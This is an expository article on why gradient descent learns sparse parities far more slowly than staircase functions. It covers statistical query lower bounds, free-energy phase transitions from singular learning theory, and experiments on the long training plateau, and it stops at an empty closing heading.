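# Sparse Parities, Staircase Functions and the Order in Which Gradient Descent Learns

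## Background: sample cost, computing cost and free energy

A sparse function takes a long string of bits as input, but only a few of those bits affect its value. Learning one from examples means finding out which bits matter and how the output depends on them. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their weights a little at a time to reduce the error, is quick on some sparse functions and extremely slow on others that look no harder. Theorists study these functions because they can calculate both how much data the problem requires and how much computation a training procedure needs, and the two numbers often differ greatly.

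Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, set two such functions side by side. Each depends on four bits z1, z2, z3 and z4, whose positions among the d input bits the learner does not know:

- z1z2z3z4, a sparse parity
- z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4, a staircase

A small network that trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on fresh examples learns the staircase in about d steps. The parity takes about d^3 steps. With d = 100 that is a hundred steps against a million, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. (For the parity, Abbe and colleagues prove the rate when the inputs are Gaussian numbers and conjecture it for bits.)

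The amount of data needed cannot explain why gradient descent learns the staircase faster than the parity. With d = 100, there are about 3.9 million ways to place the parity among the input bits, and 24 times as many ways to place the staircase, because the order of its variables matters. Identifying one candidate therefore takes more information for the staircase, about 26.5 bits compared with 22 for the parity. For both functions, the number of examples that suffices grows only like log d.

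### Functions as sums of monomials

Bits here take the values +1 and −1 rather than 1 and 0. The product of several bits is then −1 exactly when an odd number of them equal −1, so multiplication computes parity. A monomial is the product of the bits in some set S, and the monomial for the empty set is the constant 1.

Suppose the inputs are uniform, meaning that each bit is an independent fair coin flip. Then two different monomials have zero correlation. Multiplying the monomial on S by the monomial on T squares every bit that is in both sets. Each square is 1, so the product is the monomial on the bits that are in exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such bit, and its coin flip makes the product average to zero. If S = T, the product is 1 everywhere. The monomials are therefore orthogonal and have length one. There are 2^d of them, as many as there are inputs,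 so every function of d bits can be written as a weighted sum of monomials in exactly one way. This sum is the function's Fourier–Walsh expansion, and the weight on a monomial is the average of the function times that monomial.

Take the majority of three bits, which is +1 when at least two of them are +1. Over the eight equally likely inputs, the majority agrees with z1 six times and disagrees twice, so the weight on z1 is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. By symmetry z2 and z3 have the same weight. Flipping all three bits flips the majority but leaves z1z2 unchanged, so the weights on the pairs cancel to zero, as does the constant. The product z1z2z3 agrees with the majority only on the two inputs whose bits are all equal, which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. Hence

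majority(z1, z2, z3) = ½ z1 + ½ z2 + ½ z3 − ½ z1z2z3.

Orthogonality also makes the error easy to calculate. If a network has some monomials exactly right and omits the others, its mean squared error is the sum of the squared weights on the missing monomials. A network that always outputs zero therefore has error 4 on the staircase. The error falls to 3 once the network has fitted z1, to 2 once it has also fitted z1z2, and so on. The parity has no such intermediate errors. Any function of only three of its four bits has zero correlation with z1z2z3z4, so a network that has found only three of the relevant bits can do no better than error 1, the same as before it found any.

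### Samples, steps and online SGD

The sample cost of a class of functions is the number of examples n that suffices to determine the target with unlimited computation. The computing cost is the number of steps, queries or arithmetic operations that an algorithm uses to find it. The statistical–computational gap separates the number of samples that suffices from the number of samples or steps that known efficient algorithms need.

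Abbe and colleagues describe two older literatures, one statistical and one algorithmic. The statistical work showed that deep networks can learn functions of this kind from few examples, but it assumed access to the weights with the lowest error on the data, and finding those weights can be computationally hard. The algorithmic work produced fast learners for Boolean functions whose expansion has few monomials, but these algorithms do not much resemble a network trained by gradient descent.

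Most of the exact results concern a two-layer network, whose output is

f(x) = Σj aj σ(wj · x + bj).

Neuron j forms a weighted sum of the inputs with weights wj, adds a constant bj, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds aj times the result to the output. In online SGD, each step draws one fresh example, computes the gradient of the squared error on that example, and moves the weights slightly against the gradient, so t steps use n = t examples. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so a network of fixed width that needs d^3 steps needs about d^4 operations.

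The two functions already differ in the first gradient. Each input weight starts at about 1/√d. For a monomial of degree k, the average gradient on the weight of one relevant bit is proportional to the product of the weights on the other k − 1, which is of order d^(−(k−1)/2). For z1z2z3z4 with d = 100, that is about one thousandth, while the gradient fluctuates by an amount of order one from example to example. Averaging away noise a thousand times larger than the signal takes roughly a million examples, or d^3. The staircase includes the degree-1 term z1, so the average gradient on the weight of z1 is of order one from the start. Once that weight has grown, z1z2 produces a large average gradient on the weight of z2, and the remaining variables follow in the same way.

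### Statistical queries

That argument concerns one algorithm. To show that a whole family of algorithms must be slow, theorists use models that limit a learner's access to the data. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) describes the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced in 1998 and in which an oracle replaces the examples. The learner submits a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and the oracle returns the average of φ over the data, with an error of at most a tolerance τ. A tolerance of τ corresponds roughly to averaging over 1/τ² examples, so the resources a learner needs grow with both the number of its queries and their precision.

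In 2002 Bshouty and Feldman restricted the queries to correlations, in which φ has the form g(x)·y, giving the correlational statistical query (CSQ) model. Because the CSQ oracle is weaker, every lower bound against SQ algorithms also holds against CSQ algorithms, as the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) points out.

The narrower model matters because it is connected to the squared error, as *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) points out. The gradient of ½(f(x) − y)² with respect to the weights is f(x)g(x) − y·g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of the network's output. The average of f(x)g(x) depends only on the inputs. All information about the target enters through the average of y·g(x), which is a correlational query. A learner that follows noisy averages of this gradient is therefore a CSQ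 learner.

For some targets the narrowing costs nothing. *The Polynomial Method is Universal for Distribution-Free Correlational SQ Learning* (2020) recalls that SQ and CSQ are equivalent when the labels are ±1 and the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. The reason is a line of algebra. If y is +1 or −1, then

φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½ y·[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

The learner can average the first bracket without any labels, and the rest is a correlation, so the two models agree for a sparse parity. The argument does not cover the four-step staircase, because its values are even numbers from −4 to 4.

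Abbe and colleagues compare their two functions by CSQ dimension, roughly the number of candidates in a class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. Any two distinct four-bit parities are uncorrelated, so their dimension is of order d^4. Two staircases that begin with the same variable are correlated because they share a monomial. Since there are only d possible first variables, at most d staircases can be mutually uncorrelated. When the dimension is large, a typical query gives almost no information about which candidate is correct, and this implies lower bounds on the number of queries.

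Such bounds do not automatically apply to SGD. Abbe and colleagues stress that theirs apply to CSQ algorithms and to gradient descent on noisy population averages, whereas online SGD uses one example at a time. The match between the two rates is still partly unexplained. The query count can also be the wrong measure of how hard a function is for a network to learn. A CSQ learner needs no queries to find the parity of all d bits, because there is only one candidate, yet a network with random Gaussian initial weights may not learn it efficiently.

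### The free energy of a region of weights

Queries and steps measure the work of finding a solution, but Bayesian statistics describes learning without a search. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. After n examples it holds a posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss of the weights w on the data. The loss here is the negative log-likelihood, which is the squared error up to scale and a constant if the model assumes Gaussian noise. The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the integral of the prior times exp(−nL(w)) over that region. A region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior, and the odds of region A over region B are exp(F_B − F_A).

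Sumio Watanabe's theorem, the central result of singular learning theory, gives the free energy when n is large. To leading order,

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the standard rises: the weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum occupy a volume that scales like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives small examples. With one weight and loss w², the good weights form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With two weights and loss a² + b² they form a disc of area πε, and λ = 1. If the loss is a²b² instead, it vanishes along both axes, the good region is a cross-shaped neighbourhood of them, and its area is of order √ε times a logarithm. Then λ is 1/2 again, in spite of the second weight. In general λ is at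 most half the number of weights, and it falls short of that wherever many settings compute the same function. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits it takes to specify weights that halve the remaining error.

A rough derivation shows where the logarithm comes from. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL(w)) makes the contribution of weights negligible if their loss exceeds the region's minimum, L, by much more than 1/n. The remaining weights occupy a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and each has a factor of about exp(−nL). The region's total is therefore near exp(−nL)·n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is nL + λ log n. The full theorem has a further log log n term and a bounded remainder, to which the prior contributes.

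Now compare two regions. Region A is simple and inaccurate, with a high loss and a small λ. Region B is complex and accurate, with a lower loss and a larger λ. Subtraction gives

F(A) − F(B) = n·[L(A) − L(B)] − [λ(B) − λ(A)]·log n,

which is zero when

n / log n = [λ(B) − λ(A)] / [L(A) − L(B)].

Below this sample size most of the posterior lies in A, and above it most lies in B. The posterior moves in this direction because the penalty for A's higher loss grows linearly with n, while the penalty for B's complexity grows only logarithmically. The change happens only once, since n / log n rises steadily once n exceeds 3. If B has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, A never has the larger share of the posterior at any sample size to which the formula applies.

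If B's loss is lower by 0.05 and its coefficient is higher by 2, the ratio of the coefficient difference to the loss difference is 40, and the free energies cross at about n = 215. The posterior odds favour A by about 67 to 1 at n = 100 and B by about 3,000 to 1 at n = 400. A gradual change in free energy thus produces an abrupt change in the posterior, which is why researchers speak of Bayesian phase transitions.

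With more than two regions, the formula also implies an order for the transitions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows that, ignoring the bounded terms, each successive transition must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the one before. The posterior therefore starts with the improvements that add the least complexity per unit of loss removed.

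### From the posterior to gradient descent

During training, the loss often stays on a plateau, drops suddenly, and settles on another plateau. Chen and colleagues estimated λ along training runs of a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and found that the estimate rose when the loss fell. They proposed that whenever SGD moves from one plateau to another, there is a posterior transition between the same two regions at some sample size, and called this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. They also cite Abbe and colleagues' work on sparse functions as an example of the same progression from simple approximations to more complex ones.

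The conjecture is easiest to picture in online SGD, where the number of examples seen grows with every step, so n can stand for training time. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) use the same correspondence between n and training time in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, where they extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They predict that training will proceed in stages from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones.

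*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) presents a heuristic argument that SGD should resemble Bayesian sampling when steps are small and batches are small relative to the data. Under these conditions SGD behaves like Langevin dynamics, a process that moves downhill on the loss under random kicks. If the kicks are equally strong in all directions and vary little from place to place, the process settles into a version of the posterior with a rescaled loss. The noise in real gradients may not meet these conditions. Even when it does, the argument describes only the long-run result and doesn't bound the time needed to reach it, which is the whole difficulty for sparse parity.

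Only the Bayesian part has been proved, and only under certain conditions. Watanabe's theorem requires a smooth (real-analytic) model and a bound on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio near the optimum. Elliott and colleagues point out that the corresponding variance condition is not guaranteed at a non-global local minimum and must be checked case by case. The regions around such minima are the ones that matter for a sequence of stages. The theorem also describes the limit of large n, while a crossing happens at some finite n, where the bounded terms can shift or remove it. Chen and colleagues treat whether the formula holds in that range as an empirical question.

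The step from the posterior to SGD is conjecture. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation. If two regions lie far apart or have a high barrier between them, the posterior can shift from one to the other while training stays in the first. They therefore hypothesise only that a transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior, not the reverse, and they make no claim about the length of a plateau. Wang and Murfet call the idea that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours a hypothesis rather than a theorem. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, a 2026 paper, describes the evidence for a drift towards more degenerate solutions as growing, but empirical. Levine lists the link as an open problem and adds that the coefficient λ is defined for local minima, whereas a plateau may lie near a saddle,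 where some directions still lead downhill and the volume that defines λ does not shrink to zero.

Sparse functions are a hard test of the conjecture because both the posterior's sample cost and SGD's computing cost can be estimated for them. A two-layer network of fixed width has a number of weights proportional to d, and λ is at most half that number. The theorem does not justify using the leading-order formula as d grows, but if the formula still holds, the posterior should move to a four-bit parity by the time n is of order d log d. Online SGD needs about d^3 steps. Gaps this large might refute the view that networks learn in the order set by free energy, or they might only show where training and the posterior differ. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what gradient descent does during the long period before it learns the function, and what the posterior does on the same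 functions.

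## Sparse parity: few samples identify it, many queries are needed to find it

Suppose a learner knows that the label is the product of three of the 50 input bits, but not which three. There are 19,600 candidate sets. The true set matches every example. A wrong set has zero correlation with the label, so it matches a random example with probability 1/2 and m independent examples with probability 2^(−m). On average, 19,599 · 2^(−m) wrong sets match all m examples, which is about 1.2 at m = 14 and 0.009 at m = 21. With 21 examples, the chance that any wrong set still matches them all is therefore less than 1%.

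The same count works for any d and k. Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k bits out of d. To keep the chance of confusion below δ, it is enough to have

m = log₂ C(d, k) + log₂(1/δ)

examples, and the first term is at most k log₂ d. No learner can do much better, because m labels of one bit each can separate at most 2^m candidates. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, accordingly put the statistical limit at order k log d. With d = 1,000 and k = 4 there are about 41 billion candidates, and 42 examples are enough.

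Label noise raises this number only modestly. If a random 10% of the labels have the wrong sign, the true set still matches 90% of the examples, and every other set matches about half. Each label then carries 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the minimum number of examples for d = 1,000 and k = 4 rises from about 35 to about 66.

### Why a near miss looks like a random guess

These counts assume that the learner can check every candidate. That is trivial for 19,600 sets but not for 41 billion, and the number of sets grows like d^k. An obvious shortcut would be to start from a guess and improve it one bit at a time.

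Different parities are orthogonal, so a wrong guess that includes some of the right bits scores no better on average than one that includes none. If the label is z1z2z3 and the guess is z1z2z7, their product is z3z7, which averages to zero. The guess therefore matches the label exactly half the time, even though it has two of the three bits right. With d = 50, 141 three-bit sets share two bits with the target and 16,215 share none, and all of them have the same expected score. In a finite sample the scores differ by chance, but a high score for a wrong set is no evidence that it shares bits with the target.

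### From orthogonality to a bound on queries

The statistical query lower bound limits how many candidates a learner can test at once with a single function of the input. For parities, the proof is short.

The inputs are uniform and the labels are ±1, so it is enough to consider correlational queries, each given by a function g with values between −1 and 1. If the label is the parity on a set S, the exact answer to the query is the weight of g on the monomial for S. The squares of g's weights sum to the average of g², which is at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² sets can have a weight larger in absolute value than the tolerance τ. For every other set, an answer of 0 is within the tolerance.

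Now let the oracle answer 0 to every query. Each answer eliminates fewer than 1/τ² candidates, so a learner that must get down to a single candidate needs at least

τ² · [C(d, k) − 1]

queries. For a fixed tolerance this is of order d^k. With τ = 0.1 it comes to 196 queries for d = 50 and k = 3, and to about 414 million for d = 1,000 and k = 4.

The proof also shows that testing M candidates with one query takes about M times as many examples as testing one. A query can spread its weight over M parities, but then at least one of the weights is no larger than 1/√M. To detect that parity, the learner needs a tolerance of about 1/√M, and averaging to that precision takes about M examples.

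Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (presented in 1993, published in full in 1998) proved the original result for parities on any subset of the d bits. Kearns fixed a query, drew the target at random from all 2^d parities, and showed that the variance of the true answer is at most 2^(−(d+2)). The same reply is therefore accurate enough for almost every target, and a polynomial number of such replies rules out only a small fraction of the targets. The theorem needs no unproven assumption about computation. The gap it shows between examples and queries is also as wide as possible, since about d examples determine a parity on any subset, while the number of queries needed is exponential in d.

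Sparse parities need a lower bound on queries that depends on the size of the class. In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), Blum, Furst and colleagues proved that learning any class containing D almost uncorrelated functions takes at least D^(1/3)/2 queries when the tolerance is no finer than D^(−1/3). For sparse parities D is C(d, k), so this bound is of order d^(k/3). Szörényi's *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009) gives a much shorter proof and a bound of (Dτ² − 1)/2 queries at tolerance τ, which has the full order d^k when τ is fixed. The proof uses the argument above but allows for small correlations between the candidates.

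Exhaustive search comes close to the bound. It makes one query per candidate at a constant tolerance, and the learner can answer all the queries from the same examples. According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, the number of examples that is enough to answer a batch of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of queries. Exhaustive search can therefore use order d^k queries but only order k log d examples.

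### Elimination, noise and gradients

People often say that sparse parity is computationally hard, but whether that is true depends on the noise and on the kind of algorithm.

Without noise, and with somewhat more than d examples, the problem is easy. If the bits are written as 0 and 1 instead of ±1, the label is the sum, modulo 2, of the relevant bits. Each example is then a linear equation in d unknowns, where an unknown is 1 if its bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Gaussian elimination solves such a system in about d³ operations. With d = 1,000, the chance that 1,007 random examples leave more than one solution is under 1%. The method doesn't use k, so it works just as well for a parity of 500 bits. It also falls outside the statistical query model, because it works with exact individual examples instead of averages.

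Sparsity becomes useful again when there are fewer than d examples. Forty-two equations in 1,000 unknowns have at least 2^958 solutions. With high probability only one of them has exactly four ones, and elimination does not help find it. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) credits Dan Spielman with a method that takes time of order d^(k/2). It splits the four unknown bits into two pairs. The learner adds the two data columns for each of the 499,500 possible pairs, then looks for two sums that together give the column of labels. Half a million sums are far fewer than 41 billion candidates, but the exponent still grows with k.

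Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, because a single false equation can change the whole solution. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10^(−46). The best known algorithm for learning noisy parities on any subset takes time 2^(O(d/log d)), and *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) describes any improvement on it as a major open problem.

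For sparse parities with noise, exhaustive search takes time of order d^k. The conjecture, which *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) states in one line, is that no algorithm runs in time d^(o(k)), meaning that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. Better algorithms have so far reduced only the constant in front of k:

- At a constant noise rate, Valiant brought the exponent down to about 0.8k. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) reaches ωk/3, where ω is the exponent of fast matrix multiplication, from a number of examples of order k log d. This is again about 0.8k.
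- At low noise rates η, Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, give an algorithm that takes time of order (ηd/k)^k. It beats the earlier exponent of k/2 when η lies between k/d and √(k/d).

As an example of the low-noise algorithm, suppose d = 1,000, k = 4 and the noise rate is 1%. The learner picks 400 of the input bits at random, assumes they include the four relevant ones, and runs elimination on about 400 examples. The assumption holds about one time in 39, and the labels are all correct about one time in 56, so the learner should succeed after roughly two thousand attempts. At a noise rate of 10%, this example falls outside the range where the method improves on earlier ones.

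Nobody has proved the conjecture. Barak and colleagues trace its first explicit statement to Alekhnovich in 2003 and note that several cryptographic schemes depend on it. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) still reports no algorithm that contradicts it, even with unlimited examples. Some doubt is reasonable, though, because noise-tolerant algorithms can outperform statistical queries. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parities that involve only the first O(log d · log log d) bits, a class that provably takes more than polynomially many statistical queries. The query bound therefore does not prove the conjecture. Even the noiseless case is open when examples are scarce, and Chen, Shu and Zhou know of no polynomial-time algorithm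 for k = log d that uses o(d) clean examples.

For gradient descent with noisy gradients there is a theorem. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, consider a network with r weights that trains for T steps. Each entry of the gradient may be off by up to τ, and an adversary chooses the errors. They prove that if

r·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½ C(d, k),

then for some k-bit parity the weights remain statistically independent of the target throughout the T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights. The reason is the one behind the query bound. Every entry of the gradient is a correlational query, so a training step asks r queries, and for most targets the reply differs by less than τ from what it would be if the label were always zero. The errors can cancel that difference. The network then follows the same path whichever of these parities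 produced the labels.

Under this theorem, a larger network, a longer run, more precise gradients or a lucky initialisation can each make up for a shortage of the others. The bound holds for any architecture. It does not rule out a trainer that exploits fine details of single examples, as elimination does.

### Where the free energies cross

The query bound does not restrict the posterior, and the free-energy formula estimates when a network's posterior would move to the parity.

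Take d = 1,000, k = 4 and labels of which 10% are flipped. The network has two layers and four neurons, which Barak and colleagues give as the minimum width for a four-bit parity. An explicit solution shows that four are enough. Let s be the number of relevant bits that equal −1, which is a linear function of the input, and let σ(u) be u for positive u and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). Then

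4σ(s − 1) − 4σ(s − 2) + 4σ(3 − s) − 2σ(5.5 − s)

equals +1 when s is 0, 2 or 4 and −1 when s is 1 or 3, as the parity requires. If the network turns its output into a probability in the usual logistic way, multiplying this expression by about 2.2 makes it assign probability 0.9 to the right sign.

We compare two regions, the networks that output zero and the networks that compute the parity. A network that outputs zero gives both labels probability 1/2, so its loss is log 2 = 0.693 nats (units of natural logarithm). The parity network has a loss of −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats, a gain of 0.368 nats per example. As with the squared error, finding only three of the four bits does not reduce the loss.

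Each neuron has 1,000 input weights, a constant and an output weight. That makes 4 × 1,002 = 4,008 weights in all, so the learning coefficient λ of the parity region is at most 2,004. The coefficient of the zero region cannot be negative, so the difference is at most 2,004 too. The free energies cross when

n / log n = 2,004 / 0.368 ≈ 5,446,

which gives n ≈ 60,000.

Online SGD needs far more examples. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, explain how to convert the query bound into a number of examples. The gradient on one example has d entries for each neuron, so one example counts as about d queries, and d^k queries correspond to d^(k−1) examples. They also prove that a variant of SGD that keeps only the signs of the larger gradient entries needs only this many examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000 and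 k = 4, that is 10^9 examples, or 10^9 steps at one example per step, about 17,000 times the crossing.

| d | k | Candidate sets | Clean examples for under 1% confusion | Free-energy crossing, 10% flips | d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 19,600 | 21 | 1,560 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.9 million | 29 | 4,700 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 41 billion | 42 | 60,000 | 1 billion |

The last two columns are rough. The figure of 10^9 omits constants, and the theorem of Edelman and colleagues gives a more cautious figure. If each example contributes one unit of 1/τ², a network with 4,008 weights needs at least 2.6 million examples for an even chance of success, again up to logarithms, which is still about 43 times the crossing.

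The crossing is uncertain because 2,004 is only an upper bound on λ and because the formula omits some bounded terms, including the effect of the prior. A smaller λ would make the crossing earlier and widen the gap. If the omitted terms amounted to one nat per weight, the crossing would come about 12,000 examples later. They would have to reach about 230 nats per weight to delay it to 2.6 million examples, but a standard Gaussian prior contributes less than 14 nats for a weight as large as 5. Ordinary priors are therefore unlikely to close the gap at this size.

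A more basic objection is that Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed network as n grows, whereas the gap concerns growing d. The terms the theorem treats as bounded can grow with d. At the crossing there are only about 15 examples per weight. ReLU networks also violate the theorem's smoothness condition, although a polynomial activation would satisfy it. Only sampling from the posterior can show where the change happens.

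Even if the estimate is right, the network's posterior needs far more examples than the statistical limit. A Bayesian whose prior covered only the 41 billion four-bit parities would need about 66 examples for the accumulated gain, at 0.368 nats per example, to exceed log C(1,000, 4), which is 24.4 nats. The network's posterior needs up to 900 times as many because it has to determine about 4,000 real-valued weights. This part of the delay comes from the way the network represents functions, and it would remain even with unlimited computation. Only the further increase, from tens of thousands of examples to millions or a billion, is due to the computation required for search.

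That increase is easy to miss in small experiments. With d = 50 and k = 3, the estimated crossing is 1,560 examples and the online rate is 2,500. These are close enough that the omitted constants could reverse their order. A clear separation requires a longer input or a parity of more bits.

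## How networks learn sparse parity during the long plateau

The query bound sets a minimum amount of computation for gradient descent to learn sparse parity, but ordinary networks might need far more. The bound also doesn't explain how the weights change before the loss falls. Barak and colleagues studied both questions, first by training many kinds of network and then by analysing the gradient.

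### Fifteen kinds of network

The fifteen networks were trained on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with parities of 2, 3 or 4 of those bits. Six networks had two layers, with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and either the ReLU or the power z^k as activation. Eight were single neurons with an activation, such as a sine wave or a zigzag, that rises and falls often enough for one neuron to compute a parity. The last, called a PolyNet, multiplies together k weighted sums of the input.

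Barak and colleagues combined these networks with eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of initial weights and three loss functions. For each combination they tried four learning rates and 25 random runs. A combination counted as a success if, at some learning rate, at least 20% of the runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 10^5 steps. Every combination succeeded. Two-layer networks with only k neurons and a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. The transformer also needed Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

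This is a lenient test. With d = 30 and k = 4 there are 27,405 candidate sets, so a program that checked one random set per step would also succeed within 10^5 steps about 97% of the time. The success rates alone don't show how the networks find the relevant bits.

For almost every network, the error stays near 50% for most of the run and then drops quickly to zero. For short inputs, the number of training steps needed grows as a power of the input length d, with an exponent roughly proportional to k, as the query bound would suggest. The exponent increases for longer inputs if the learning rate stays constant, so the d^(order k) scaling has been observed only on small problems. All these runs used fresh examples at every step, which avoids the delayed generalisation that can occur on a fixed dataset.

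### Evidence against random search

The dependence of the plateau's length on k is evidence against the idea that SGD wanders through the weights until it happens on the right bits. Such a blind search should take time exponential in d, even for a parity of two bits, because the initial weights do not favour functions of few bits and the chance that they start close to a solution is exponentially small in d.

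The spread of finishing times is further evidence against random search. A random search over candidate sets has the same chance of success at every step, so 6.7% of runs, or about 67,000 in a million, would finish in less than a tenth of the median time. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none finish near the start, although some took much longer than the median.

Training time varied widely between runs, mainly because of their initial weights. When Barak and colleagues trained repeatedly from the same initial weights on different random examples, the runs finished at similar times. In a random search, the randomness of individual steps would affect the finishing time more.

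Adding neurons also helped less than it would if the network were searching at random, since a thousand independent random searches need about a thousandth of the time of one. Barak and colleagues trained networks on three-bit parities with d = 30, 40 and 50, varying the width from a single neuron to three million, with 1,000 runs in each setting. The time to learn levelled off in the widest networks. Width helped mainly by making extremely slow runs less common.

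The networks do not seem to be using Gaussian elimination either. Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, but a ReLU network with 100 neurons learned a three-bit parity of 50 bits even when 49% of the labels were flipped. This is possible because gradient learning averages over many examples. If a fraction p of the labels have the wrong sign, every correlation with the label is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At p = 0.49 this factor is 0.02, so a gradient learner needs about 2,500 times as many examples to estimate the correlations with the same relative precision.

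### How the first gradient distinguishes relevant bits

A set of bits that nearly matches the correct one predicts the parity no better than a random guess, so it is surprising that gradient descent can make gradual progress. It can because each neuron responds to all the inputs at once rather than guessing a set of bits, and its response correlates slightly with many different monomials.

Consider one ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, and let d be odd so that its weighted sum is never zero. The loss is −y·f(x), the correlation loss, which keeps only the part of the squared error that involves both the label and the output. The derivative of the ReLU is 1 if the sum of the inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. The average gradient on the weight of bit i is therefore

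−E[ y · xi · 1(x1 + … + xd > 0) ],

where E means the average over inputs and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If bit i is relevant, the two copies of xi cancel, and y·xi is the monomial on the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xi is a monomial on k + 1 bits. The indicator is ½ plus half the majority function, so each entry of the gradient is, up to sign and a factor of ½, a Fourier–Walsh coefficient of the majority function, with degree k − 1 for a relevant bit and k + 1 for an irrelevant one.

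The majority of five bits has coefficient 3/8 on each single bit and −1/8 on each product of three bits. When d = 5 and the label is x1x2, the gradient therefore has size 3/16 on the two relevant weights and 1/16 on the other three. A learner could find the parity by picking the two weights whose gradients are largest in size.

The two weights still differ for longer inputs, but both become small. Because the majority function is always ±1, its squared weights add up to 1. By symmetry, all monomials of degree j have the same weight. There are about d^j of them for fixed j, so each weight is at most of order d^(−j/2). An exact formula shows that the odd-degree weights are of this order, and that the weight of degree k − 1 is (d − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the weight of degree k + 1. The difference in size between these two weights, which Barak and colleagues call the Fourier gap, is therefore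 of order d^(−(k−1)/2). Averaging out the noise then takes about d^(k−1) examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

The constant omitted from d^(k−1) can be large. With d = 101 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.00040 on a relevant weight and 0.000012 on an irrelevant one, while the entry from a single example is 0, 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging about 120 million examples makes the gap six standard deviations wide, which is enough for the four relevant entries to be the largest with 99% confidence. The formula gives only about one million examples.

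Starting with any mixture of +1 and −1 weights instead of all ones changes only the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes. Whether k is odd or even does matter, because the majority function has no even-degree Fourier weights. When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so a neuron of this kind has no gradient signal. Adding a suitable constant to the neuron's sum breaks the symmetry and restores the signal.

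In deeper networks, the later layers can provide a signal that the first layer lacks. Barak and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers whose neurons square their input. A squared sum has degree 2, so its average gradient contains no information about a four-bit parity when only the first layer is trained. When they trained all the layers together, the later layers contributed a factor that raised the degree of the gradient, and all ten runs learned the parity within 20,000 steps for inputs of up to 30 bits.

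### From the Fourier gap to a theorem about networks

Knowing the relevant bits is not the same as computing their parity. Barak and colleagues prove that a complete two-layer ReLU network does both, under these conditions:

- k is even, and d is odd and at least of order k⁴, up to a logarithm
- every initial hidden weight is +1 or −1 at random
- the number of hidden neurons is of order 2^k·k, up to a logarithm, and does not depend on d
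- each batch contains order d^k examples, again up to a logarithm

SGD on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), then brings the expected loss below any chosen ε in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

In the proof, the first SGD step finds the relevant bits. Its weight decay, a term that shrinks the weights, is strong enough to erase the initial values and leave only a multiple of the batch gradient. Every useful neuron then has large, nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and small weights elsewhere. For the remaining steps, the hidden layer stays fixed and SGD adjusts only the output weights, which is a convex problem with no bad local minima. The width includes a factor of 2^k so that enough neurons are likely to be useful, since a neuron is useful only if its k relevant weights begin with the same sign.

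The batch is about d times larger than the Fourier gap alone would require. After the first step, each irrelevant weight has a small random error, and about d such errors together change the neuron's sum by an amount that grows like √d. Each weight must therefore be √d times more precise, which takes d times as many examples.

This theorem does not explain most of the experiments, because it replaces the whole plateau with a single accurate step. In the experiments, networks also learned with batches as small as one example and with uniform or Gaussian initial weights. For those weights, Barak and colleagues calculated the Fourier gaps exactly at d = 15 and often found them comparable to the majority function's, but they left a general proof open.

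### Why the loss stays flat

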